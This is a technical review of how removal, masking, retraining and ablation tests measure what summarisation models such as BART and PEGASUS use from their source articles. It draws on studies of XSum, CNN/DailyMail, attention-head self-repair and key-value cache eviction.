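Hooker and colleagues propose removing the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images, training a new network, and measuring its accuracy. They checked this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, removing the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the useless features had mattered, but with retraining it held until they started removing the informative ones.

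Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for one particular trained model the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because the researcher removed some words and that model's output changed. Their own objection to strange inputs is that a model's response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting parameters. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so one that depends on those accidents misleads them.

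One solution is to make the altered inputs familiar to the classifier. Researchers trained text classifiers on each example twice, once intact and once with between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. The highest comprehensiveness scores that a random search could find then fell on every dataset tested, by as much as 24 points. Some of the importance that removal tests had assigned to those tokens may therefore have come from the unfamiliarity of the altered inputs. But the training could also have taught the classifiers to rely less on any one word, in which case the scores would have fallen because the tokens really did matter less.

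The method of removal matters most for models without this training. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa. The two least damaging methods were hiding the tokens with an attention mask and replacing them with a placeholder. Setting their vectors to zero was up to 10.45 points worse, and averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The attention mask result is mildly reassuring about Cao and Wang's method, which also hides tokens through attention. But Hase and colleagues removed at most 80 percent of the tokens in this comparison, and a salience mask hides a larger share from the heads that use it.

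Xu and Durrett address the same worry by comparing ways of ranking source words and sentences under four conditions: showing BART only a few tokens, masking a few tokens, showing only a few sentences, and deleting a few sentences. The sentence conditions always leave grammatical text, while the token conditions often don't. The ranking methods compared similarly in all four, so the strangeness of the input probably didn't determine which method came out best. It could still account for much of any one drop.

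### What retraining changes

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model. If the new model does well without certain words, the task doesn't require them, but the original model may still have relied on them.

The result of a removal test can depend heavily on how the model was trained. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. It could still predict the next number half the time with 40 percent of the sequence corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90 percent corrupted. Most positions would therefore appear dispensable in a removal test after the further training, although the model needed many of them before it. Number sequences are unusually easy to reconstruct, so the gap would probably be smaller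 for news articles.

A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. This could be a serious problem for summarisation. If researchers retrained BART with masks made by matching articles to reference summaries, the visible words would be the words of the summary, and BART could learn to string them together.

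Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias in the retraining test. Blurring a map of pixel importance can't add information about the model, yet the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the removed area. On one dataset, removing a random half of the pixels left the retrained network with 71 percent accuracy, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 percent. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so scattered gaps destroy little information. Similarly, deleting a paragraph of text may lower accuracy more than deleting the same number of scattered words.

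### Parts of the model that compensate

A removal test can also understate how much the removed part matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a language model and found that other layers compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of decoder-only models.

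Rushing and Nanda first measure an attention head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the correct next token's score before softmax. They then replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measure how far that score falls. If the direct effect was 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They call this compensation self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the later parts of the model overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

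Some self-repair occurs because the model divides its final hidden state by a measure of that state's length before producing scores. Removing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's score was 15 and the removal takes away 0.5, an enlargement of 2 percent raises the remaining 14.5 to 14.79, for a net fall of only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30 percent of self-repair, though they treat the figure as rough.

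Some neurons respond more specifically. They partly cancel what an earlier head has added, and they cancel less when that head adds nothing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that behave the same way. After the researchers disabled three heads that copy a name into the answer, two heads that normally lower that name's score accounted for 39 percent of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether an attention head is irrelevant, or important but replaceable, when the rest of the model fully compensates for its removal. A removal test can't distinguish these cases. They add that this ambiguity matters less for finding a model's main components, because compensation is usually incomplete and a few components have far larger effects than the rest.

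The unmasked heads could have compensated for Cao and Wang's masks on XSum and hidden an effect. This is only a possibility, since Rushing and Nanda studied compensation in decoder-only models, not in BART's cross-attention. Such compensation would also give little support to Ma and colleagues, because the summary would still have the context that other heads supply.

### What fills the gap

Researchers who disable a head must replace its output with something. Zeros are the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and therefore repeats its main experiments with averages. Which replacement does more damage can vary. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeros significantly less damaging than averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language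 Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeros too aggressive in a language model, since they can disrupt later components that matter for the task. Rushing and Nanda found cases where zeroing a helpful head raised the correct token's score, purely because of the rescaling.

Using an average, or a value from another input, as the replacement keeps the model closer to its normal state than using zeros. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), such replacements delete only the information that varies between inputs. If a full stop contributed the same vector in every article, replacing it with an average would change nothing, while zeros would remove that contribution. An average can also fail to delete information that does vary, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes. If only one text in the sample is long enough to have a 500th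 token, the average at position 500 is that text's own value, so the replacement deletes nothing.

Masking tokens also replaces their share of the output with the mean of the visible tokens. For example, a head might put 60 percent of its attention on the hidden tokens, with a mean value of 4 for the visible tokens and 1 for the hidden ones. These two means and the other two in the table are invented.

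| What fills the hidden 60 percent | Mean value there | Head's output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Zeros | 0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Average over many articles | 1.5 | 2.5 | +0.3 |
| Values from another article | 3 | 3.4 | +1.2 |
| Mean of the visible tokens (a mask) | 4 | 4.0 | +1.8 |

The same tokens can look unimportant in one test and decisive in another, and even the direction of the change differs between tests, so we can't predict what a mask will do from a test that uses averages. Masking is the right way to find out whether masking harms summaries, but a poor way to find out what the hidden positions contain.

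Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate the effect of losing content from the effect of the shift in attention that masking also causes. They randomly set token vectors to zero in Llama and Mistral models, choosing tokens according to the importance scores under test. They either keep the original attention weights, so that the output changes mainly because content is missing, or let the model recompute them for the altered text, so that the shift in attention also affects the output.

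### Controls for a test on XSum

Four controls could help to show whether a masked summariser suffers from lost context or from strange input.

A random mask of the same size is the obvious control for a salience mask, but a weak one when the masks hide most of the text. Size has to match because, as Huang and Chan show, an earlier scoring method favored importance scores with a higher average, which kept more of the text. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. But if a full salience mask and a random mask each hide 96 percent of the article, the random mask hides about 96 percent of the tokens that the salience mask hides. Both lose nearly the same context, so the comparison mostly measures the value of the few visible words. Smaller masks would be more useful. One run could hide 40 rejected tokens close to salient words, and another could hide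 40 equally scattered rejected tokens far from any salient word. If the needed context lies nearby, Ma and colleagues' argument predicts more harm from the first run.

Comparing two masks that hide the same share of a head's attention controls for the change in the visible weights. Hiding 60 percent of the attention multiplies every visible weight by 2.5, whether the hidden tokens are a few full stops or several hundred ordinary words. If both masks did similar damage, the increase in the weights would be the likely cause. If hiding the words did much more damage, the loss of their content would be the better explanation, provided the two masks changed the head's output by similar amounts. They may not, because full stops may have short value vectors.

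Retraining BART with masks would make it familiar with them. Random masks are safer for this than salience masks because their gaps reveal nothing about the summary. If the retrained model still did worse on XSum with the rejected words hidden, but no worse on CNN/DailyMail, the unfamiliarity of masks would be an unlikely explanation. If its performance on XSum fully recovered, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model might have learned to get the same context through other heads. Saito and colleagues' small gain on XSum, after training BART with its attention scaled by salience, is ambiguous for the same reason.

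The last control uses paraphrase instead of deletion. "The council will not close the library" could become "The council is keeping the library open" in one version of an article and "The council will not repaint the library" in another. Both replacements are ordinary English and should be about equally natural, but only the second loses the fact that the library is staying open. If the summary changed only in the second version, BART would need the content rather than the exact wording. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAGent, a similar automatic test that replaces each token with plausible alternatives. Such alternatives can change the meaning, so a person would have to check that the paraphrases preserve it. Because paraphrasing changes the text before the encoder runs, it can show that a summary needs a fact, but not that the decoder has to get the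 fact from the positions a mask would hide.

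## Does extreme summarisation need the whole source?

Ma and colleagues assume that XSum summaries need context from the whole article. Narayan and colleagues illustrate a similar claim with the article about the deaths on a beach near Lisbon. The facts in its summary come from the first, second, ninth and fourteenth of the article's 16 sentences, so they are spread over most of its length but come from only a quarter of its sentences. Narayan and colleagues also cite the low score of the best single sentence, but that doesn't show that a summary needs the whole article either, because heavy rewording would lower the score even if one sentence held every fact.

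A salience mask hides words that the summary doesn't use. It can do harm in the way Ma and colleagues propose only if the summariser does worse without sentences that contribute no facts to the summary. Showing that the facts are scattered through the source doesn't establish this.

### Counting source sentences

Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, had expert annotators read 2,000 article-summary pairs from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Some summaries were the datasets' own references and the others came from PEGASUS. The annotators decided, for each article sentence, whether it would be valuable in writing the summary or whether someone could write the summary without it. Suhara and Alikaniotis call the valuable ones source sentences. The annotators then said whether they could write the summary from those sentences alone.

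Annotators agreed closely on both questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8. In an earlier pilot with three labels (essential, related and unrelated), agreement was only 0.443. Annotators apparently find it hard to tell sentences that supply a fact from those that supply background, which is the distinction that matters most here.

The averages below cover only the pairs whose summary text the annotators judged possible to write from the source sentences. CNN/DailyMail summaries have several sentences, so each CNN/DailyMail pair contains just one of them.

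| Summary | Pairs | Sentences in article | Source sentences | Share of article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, reference | 119 | 10.28 | 3.40 | 33.1% |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 119 | 10.28 | 3.09 | 30.1% |
| CNN/DailyMail sentence, reference | 505 | 11.56 | 2.03 | 17.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail sentence, PEGASUS | 468 | 11.58 | 1.72 | 14.9% |

Suhara and Alikaniotis compare an average of 3.40 source sentences for human summaries on XSum with 1.72 for machine summaries on CNN/DailyMail. The like-for-like comparisons are 3.40 with 2.03 for human summaries and 3.09 with 1.72 for machine summaries. Suhara and Alikaniotis also write that PEGASUS tends to use more source sentences than the references on XSum, but on average it uses slightly fewer.

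An XSum summary therefore draws on about one more source sentence than a single sentence of a CNN/DailyMail summary does. This gives some support to the idea that XSum summaries combine more scattered information. But a whole CNN/DailyMail summary has three or four sentences, so it could draw on six to eight source sentences if each of its sentences drew on different ones. That is about twice as many as an XSum summary draws on.

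The articles in this sample are short because Suhara and Alikaniotis left out those with more than 15 sentences to make the work manageable. The average XSum article has almost 20. Longer articles might have more source sentences, or just more detail that the summary leaves out. In both datasets, source sentences are most common near the start and tend to lie close together, though some occur throughout the article.

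### Deleting the other sentences

Suhara and Alikaniotis then gave the summarisers only the source sentences. They also tested LexRank, an older method that copies the sentences most similar to the rest of the article.

| | XSum: all sentences | XSum: source sentences only | CNN/DailyMail: all sentences | CNN/DailyMail: source sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 53.40 | 48.36 (−5.04) | 47.13 | 47.55 (+0.42) |
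| BART | 50.32 | 47.29 (−3.03) | 45.56 | 47.53 (+1.97) |
| LexRank | 19.84 | 23.36 (+3.52) | 37.30 | 45.45 (+8.15) |

These are ROUGE-1 scores. On XSum, ROUGE-2 also fell, by 4.87 for PEGASUS and 3.62 for BART. This is better evidence for Ma and colleagues than the similar deletion test by Saito and colleagues, because here people chose the sentences. Saito and colleagues used an automatic selector that was poor on XSum and may have removed the main content. LexRank's improvement on XSum shows that the remaining text matched the references better than the full article did, yet PEGASUS and BART still got worse.

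The sample is small, at 119 articles, and Suhara and Alikaniotis give no significance test. If the change in ROUGE-1 had a standard deviation of 15 points across articles, which is a guess, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. PEGASUS's drop would be 3.7 times that, and BART's would be 2.2 times. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Missing facts are an unlikely cause, since the annotators had judged that they could write these summaries from the source sentences alone. Suhara and Alikaniotis suggest that the other sentences provide context that gives the summariser "confidence". They show two cases where PEGASUS invented details when it lacked that context. One article reports that the Conservatives won Derbyshire County Council and names their leader there as Barry Lewis. Given the full article, PEGASUS wrote that the Conservatives had taken control of the council,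 but given only the source sentences, it attributed a comment to "Conservative leader Simon Danczuk", a name that doesn't appear in the article. In the other case, the article says that a blogger was released on bail, but the summary from the source sentences says he was released without charge.

The shorter input could also have caused the drop. Keeping a third of a 275-token article leaves about 90 tokens, far fewer than the XSum average of nearly 500, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies. Shortening the CNN/DailyMail articles did no harm, which counts against this explanation. However, the source sentences for a whole CNN/DailyMail summary probably made a longer text, and a summariser that mostly copies may cope better with fragments. Replacing the deleted sentences with neutral filler of the same length would help test this. If PEGASUS's performance then recovered, length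 would be the likely cause.

### Hiding sentences from the decoder

A cross-attention mask may preserve context that BART needs, even if deleting sentences removes it. Deletion prevents the encoder from using those sentences, whereas Cao and Wang's mask on XSum leaves the encoder unchanged and restricts only 12 cross-attention heads.

Manakul and Gales (2021), in *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems*, tested a restriction between the two. BART's encoder processed the full article, but its decoder could attend to only a few sentences. At each step and in each layer, they ranked the sentences by total attention weight, averaged over the heads, and kept the top few. All 16 heads in the layer had to use the same sentences.

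On CNN/DailyMail, keeping only the five sentences with the most attention lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.03 to 43.94, while keeping five random sentences lowered it to 39.06. The score barely fell with the top five even though they held only about half of the attention weight, and it took 25 sentences to reach 90 percent. Manakul and Gales suggest that much of the hidden attention was on full stops, which Kobayashi and colleagues found to have short vectors in BERT.

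They then estimated how many sentences the decoder needed to match its full-attention score. For the longer documents, they used LoBART, a version of BART that accepts up to 4,096 tokens.

| Dataset | Average sentences | Sentences needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 28.7 | about 5 | 17% |
| XSum | 17.4 | about 10 | 57% |
| Spotify podcasts | 330.8 | about 30 | 9% |
| arXiv papers | 237.0 | about 30 | 13% |

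Summarising an XSum article requires twice as many source sentences as summarising a CNN/DailyMail article, even though XSum articles are shorter. Manakul and Gales attribute this to XSum's summaries being more abstractive. The result is good evidence that XSum summaries depend on more of the article, and neither broken text nor a short encoder input can explain it.

Ten sentences is a rough figure. Manakul and Gales estimated it from the first 2,000 test articles, and deciding where a curve flattens is partly a matter of judgement. The ten sentences can differ between layers and steps, so BART may use more than ten over a whole summary. But ranking by attention may keep some sentences only because their full stops receive high attention, in which case ten would overstate how much content the decoder needs.

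A strict enough limit on every cross-attention head seems to hurt XSum summaries, but Cao and Wang's mask on 12 heads left the score unchanged, most likely because the other 180 heads supplied whatever the masked ones had lost.

### One summary word at a time

Xu and Durrett first asked which individual words in a summary need the article at all. They compared BART's prediction from the full article with two predictions made without it, one by the original pre-trained BART and one by the version trained to summarise. They measured the distance between two predictions by summing the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, which gives a number between 0 and 2.

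For 69.6 percent of words on XSum, both predictions made without the article were at least 0.5 away from the prediction made with the full article, so these words need the source. For another 17.6 percent, both were within 0.5, so BART was acting like an ordinary language model. About half of these words are prepositions and determiners, and others complete a familiar name, such as "Nations" after "United".

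For 2.1 percent of words, only the version of BART trained on summaries could predict the word without the article. Some of these words belong to stock phrases it had learned from XSum, such as "in our series of letters from African journalists", which begins 0.5 percent of the dataset's summaries. For another 2.5 percent, only the original BART could do so, and about 8 percent of words fit none of these groups.

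Xu and Durrett then gave BART one sentence of the article at a time, along with the summary so far, and recorded the highest probability BART assigned to the next word given any one of those sentences.

| Best single sentence | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Third quartile | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For half of the words on XSum, a single source sentence is enough for the model to give the word a probability of at least 0.96. The datasets differ mainly in the hardest quarter of cases, where one sentence often isn't enough on XSum.

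Xu and Durrett's search of sentence pairs, described earlier, found that a pair was enough when no single sentence was in 6.0 percent of cases on XSum and 16.7 percent on CNN/DailyMail. If XSum summaries combined more information from different sentences, the XSum rate should be the higher one. It is unclear whether these are shares of all words or only of those for which no single sentence reached 0.5. If the latter, the two rates are not directly comparable, because XSum has more such words. The search also missed words that need three or more sentences.

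Most of the pair cases came near the start of a summary, where the words determine what the summary will be about. Broad context seems most likely to matter there, and tests on later words can easily miss its effect because BART generated the preceding words with the whole article available. A single sentence may be enough for the next word only because those earlier words have narrowed the possibilities.

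Combining sentences can also introduce errors. One article says that the rider Charlotte Dujardin and her horse Valegro won Olympic gold, and that the next Olympics will be the horse's last. BART combined the two sentences and wrote that Dujardin was retiring.

Another of Xu and Durrett's tests roughly indicates how much the rest of the article adds. For XSum words that need the source, they measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability BART gives the word it originally chose. The table shows the best result from any of their ranking methods and also converts the loss to a typical probability.

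| Text available | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Best-ranked sentence | 1.68 | 0.19 |
| Four best-ranked sentences | 1.09 | 0.34 |
| Full article | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Four sentences provide 95 percent of the improvement that the full article provides. Four is close to the annotators' average of 3.1 to 3.4 source sentences, although Xu and Durrett chose the four sentences separately for each word.

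The remaining difference of 0.17 is small for one word but adds up over a summary. An average XSum summary has 23 words, of which about 16 would need the source. A loss of 0.17 on each would make the original summary about 15 times less probable. By this rough calculation, BART could write a noticeably different summary even when a few sentences are nearly enough for every word.

### Attention as a guide to source sentences

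If a few sentences supply most of an XSum summary, attention weights should help find them. Suhara and Alikaniotis tested this by ranking each article's sentences with eight methods and comparing the rankings with the annotators' labels. For cross-attention, they scored each sentence by its attention weight, averaged over its tokens, the summary's tokens, and all heads and layers. For perplexity gain, they scored it by how much deleting it raised the summary's perplexity. The table gives mean average precision for PEGASUS summaries, where a score of 1 means that every source sentence ranked above all the non-source sentences.

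| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gain | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| SimCSE (similarity in meaning) | 0.702 | 0.847 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning) | 0.688 | 0.854 |
| ROUGE (shared words) | 0.674 | 0.848 |
| PMI (statistical association) | 0.632 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5, asked for a score | 0.541 | 0.504 |
| LexRank | 0.530 | 0.423 |
| Cross-attention | 0.476 | 0.354 |

Cross-attention came last on both datasets, below even LexRank, which doesn't use the summary. In an example about a contract for a wind-farm port, perplexity gain ranked the two source sentences first and second. Cross-attention ranked neither in its top two, and its highest-ranked sentence was the last of the article's 14.

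The annotators' labels show what a person would use, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that attention misrepresents PEGASUS. But perplexity gain measures an effect on PEGASUS itself, and it agrees well with the annotators. PEGASUS therefore seems to rely largely on the same sentences as people would, and average attention fails to identify them. Full stops are a likely reason, because nearly every sentence has one and the averaging formula includes them. A large part of each sentence's score may therefore be unrelated to its content.

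Xu and Durrett got a better result from attention by using only BART's last layer and ignoring special tokens such as the start token. They compared it with two gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive a word's probability is to small changes in each input token's vector. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up the sensitivity at several points between a blank input and the real one. They also tested occlusion, which masks each token or removes each sentence and measures the change in the word's probability.

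| Ranking method | Loss with only the top sentence | Loss without the top four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.68 | 2.60 |
| Input gradients | 1.86 | 2.48 |
| Attention | 1.93 | 2.45 |
| Occlusion | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Order in the article | 2.61 | 1.83 |
| Random | 2.99 | 1.49 |

A good ranking gives a low loss in the first column and a high one in the second. Attention was far better than chance and only somewhat worse than integrated gradients. These figures are for XSum words that need the source. Xu and Durrett ranked the sentences separately for each word, whereas Suhara and Alikaniotis combined all the words of a summary, including those that don't need the source. The papers also used different models and standards of success, so we can't say which difference matters most. At the least, the usefulness of attention depends heavily on which layers, tokens and words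 go into the average.

### Facts that the article doesn't contain

More than half of XSum references contain important information that a reader couldn't get from the article. Suhara and Alikaniotis report whether annotators thought they could write each summary from its source sentences.

| Summaries | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, reference | 30.3% | 18.1% | 51.7% |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 37.3% | 15.4% | 47.3% |
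| CNN/DailyMail, reference | 87.7% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS | 95.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Maynez and colleagues found even more unsupported content. Three annotators checked each of 500 XSum references, and in 76.9 percent all three marked at least one word as unsupported. Of the 500 references, 73.1 percent added something a reader couldn't infer from the article, 7.4 percent misrepresented something in it, and some did both. The two studies used different rules, with Suhara and Alikaniotis telling their annotators to excuse missing exact numbers and the full forms of abbreviations. Their "partly" and "no" answers together make up 69.8 percent, which is fairly close to Maynez and colleagues' figure.

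Much of the added content consists of names and numbers. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) breaks down the same 500 references and reports 35.9 percent for added names and other entities and 18.2 percent for added numbers, apparently as shares of all 500.

Access to the whole article can give a summariser cues that help it recall, from training, a fact the article doesn't state. In one of Xu and Durrett's examples, an article reports that the cyclist Atherton won the last race of the season, and BART's summary says she won the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup". The word "UCI" isn't in the article. BART gave it a probability of 0.16 when shown the best single sentence, but 0.71 when shown two sentences together. One says the world champion had already secured the World Cup, and the other names her team and the Australian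 and French riders she beat. Together they probably identified the competition.

Cues of this kind could explain why the results on XSum seem to conflict. Many sentences in an article about cycling hint at the sport and the competition. If we delete most of them, BART or PEGASUS has less context and may predict wrongly, as with "Simon Danczuk". If we hide them from only 12 cross-attention heads, the same hints can still reach the summary through other parts of the model. Deletion would then lower ROUGE by several points, while the salience mask would change almost nothing. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

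If so, the deletion test would also understate the role of context across XSum, because Suhara and Alikaniotis tested only articles whose summaries people could write from the source sentences. Cues should matter more for the other articles, where the summariser has to add facts from memory to match the reference.

A summariser given more cues can still write false summaries. Maynez and colleagues found that 73.1 percent of a BERT-based summariser's XSum summaries had content the article didn't support. Over 90 percent of its additions and distortions were wrong. When context raises the ROUGE score on XSum, part of the gain may come from better guesses about names and dates rather than a better understanding of the whole article.

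### Measuring how much of a source a task needs

Researchers have proposed more general measures of how much of its source a task requires. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *ETHIC*, define information coverage by dividing a text C into T chunks of up to 512 tokens and asking GPT-4o whether each chunk is necessary, or potentially necessary, for the query q:

$$\text{coverage}(C, q) = \frac{\text{number of necessary chunks}}{T}$$

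They applied this to existing tests of long-context models and found coverage of 9.6 percent for LooGLE, 35.4 percent for L-Eval and 56.1 percent for ZeroSCROLLS. Their own benchmark averages 91.0 percent, and the models they tested did much worse on it than on tasks with low coverage, even with the same input texts. Its summarising tasks reach 91.7 to 98.1 percent, but only because the model has to summarise every section separately. A single short summary of the same book could need far less of the text.

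This measure is too coarse for XSum. An average XSum article has 489 tokens and fits into one chunk, so its coverage could only be 0 or 100 percent. The nearest sentence-level equivalent is the annotators' figure of about a third.

In *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022) count how many source documents are needed to cover the content of a multi-document summary. In some popular datasets, one document often covers all of it. This weakens the objection that, if Ma and colleagues were right, masking should have hurt the summaries of several articles in Multi-News, because a summary with a long input may not depend on much of it.

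Both of these measures describe a task or a finished summary. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures what a particular model uses. It distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to write it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a false statement without supporting it. The source sentences that annotators select are closer to support, while removal tests measure causes.

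Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a decoder-only model, summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. They counted a sentence as relevant to a statement in the summary if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long articles. Like other leave-one-out tests, this one can miss sentences whose facts are repeated elsewhere in the article.

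Their full method handles repetition better. It removes random sets of sentences, typically half the article at a time, and fits a linear model to the log-odds, giving each sentence a score. In the earlier example of the rail strike, "ends" has a probability of 0.90 (log-odds 2.2) if either of two sentences is present and 0.10 (log-odds −2.2) if neither is. Removing the first sentence lowers the log-odds by 4.4 when the second is also missing, which happens half the time, and has no effect otherwise. Each sentence therefore scores about 2.2 instead of 0, minus a small reduction from the fitting procedure. Applied to XSum, the method would show how many sentences affect each summary, including those that repeat a fact.

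### Current language models

Most recent work on large language models looks at which parts of a long source appear in the summary. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries from nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human-written plot summaries from Wikipedia. It used 150 novels, averaging 147,173 tokens. Another language model matched each summary sentence with the chapters it describes, and the researchers counted how much of the summary went to each chapter. The models' summaries distributed their coverage differently from the human ones and put more emphasis on the ends of the novels.

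Some of that content may not have come from the supplied text. When Hicke and colleagues gave the models only the title and author, the models still produced summaries, though these averaged at most 477 tokens, compared with at least 763 when the text was supplied. If a summary of a well-known novel includes a sentence about chapter 12, that doesn't show that the model used the text of that chapter.

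Other studies find uneven coverage of long sources. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested five models on debates and found that speakers in the middle got too little space. Hierarchical summarisation, which summarises parts of a text before combining them, consistently reduced the problem. *ARC* (2025) found that models drew more on the beginning and end of their sources, especially in long legal cases, where the human summaries showed no such fixed pattern. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries are less faithful to the middle of long documents.

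A passage's position in the source can have little or no effect on the summary. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the average similarity between summary and source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning of the source, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. For summaries of several documents, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that earlier documents had more influence, but *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found minimal effects of position in 13 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. XSum articles are thousands of times shorter than the longest context windows, so difficulties with long texts probably matter little for them.

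*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested which questions summaries of different lengths could answer. For medical studies, 10-word summaries tended to include the study's focus and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A 23-word XSum summary would likewise have room for little beyond the basic facts, which may come from only a few sentences of the source.

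But a model may need much more of the article to decide which facts are basic. In the Lisbon article, the witnesses' accounts contribute few words to the summary, yet they could help a model recognise that the deaths are the main point. Counting the parts of the source that appear in a summary can't detect this use of context. A removal test could, but none of the studies of current models described here included one for one-sentence news summaries. Suhara and Alikaniotis warn that their own results may not carry over from PEGASUS to GPT-style models. Repeating their deletion test with a current model would be straightforward because the labelled articles are public. Besides computing ROUGE, the test would need people to check the facts in the summaries, because a current model may recall many of the missing names and dates from training.

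## Dropping and down-weighting low-attention tokens in current language models

Engineers already delete low-attention tokens from large language models to save memory. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with 30 billion parameters, whose key-value cache takes up 180 gigabytes when it processes 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at once. Cache eviction deletes some of the stored keys and values during generation, usually those of tokens with low attention scores. Its developers' tests on many kinds of task show when a model can do without the tokens it attends to least. Most of these tests use open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

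### Eviction by total attention

H2O gives the cache a fixed number of places. Half go to the most recent tokens and half to "heavy hitters", the tokens with the highest total attention so far. Each time the model processes a new token, the software does the following in each head:

1. It computes the new token's attention weights over the cached tokens.
2. It adds each weight to that token's running total.
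3. If the cache is over its limit, it deletes the token with the lowest total, leaving out the most recent ones.

In this example, which uses invented attention weights, a cache has four places, two of them reserved for recent tokens. The text is "Strike not over." and the full stop is the newest token.

| Token | Total before | Weight from the full stop | New total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
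| Start token | 2.90 | 0.60 | 3.50 | kept, highest total |
| Strike | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | kept, second-highest total |
| not | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | deleted |
| over | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | kept, recent |
| Full stop | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | kept, recent |

The head permanently loses "not", even if a later word depends on it. This may be harmless, because the hidden state at "over" may already reflect the negation. The start token is safe from removal, partly because every later token could add to its attention total. *G-KV* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such totals can lead the software to neglect tokens near the end of a long text.

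Zhang and colleagues justify deleting tokens on the grounds that attention is sparse. They ran OPT models on Wikipedia text and counted a weight as zero if it was below 1 percent of the highest weight for the same query. Over 95 percent of the weights were zero in almost all layers, and they conclude that 5 percent of the cache is enough to produce the same next token. But this measure only counts the small weights and does not add them up. If a head gives 0.50 to the start token and spreads the other 0.50 evenly over 1,000 words, each word gets 0.0005. That is below the threshold of 0.005, so the head counts as 99.9 percent sparse, but deleting the words would remove half of its attention. According to the masking formula given earlier, that can change a head's output a great deal.

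They also masked the heavy hitters, and accuracy fell drastically. This shows that some high-attention tokens are necessary, but probably not because of what they mean. The heavy hitters likely include attention sinks, and removing those alone can make a model fail.

### What the H2O tests required

Most of the published scores come from multiple-choice questions with five worked examples in the prompt. In the table, both reduced caches keep 20 percent of the entries, and the "recent only" cache keeps just the latest tokens.

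| Task | Full cache, five examples | Full cache, no examples | Recent only | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | 80.1 | 78.9 | 57.9 | 79.2 |
| COPA | 81.0 | 76.0 | 56.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.8 | 41.4 | 28.4 | 43.8 |
| Winogrande | 71.5 | 70.0 | 51.3 | 71.7 |

H2O scores close to or above the full cache. But removing all five examples from the prompt lowers scores by only 1.2 to 5 points, so most of the prompt was not very useful to begin with. These tasks therefore can't show whether a model can still understand a text without most of its tokens.

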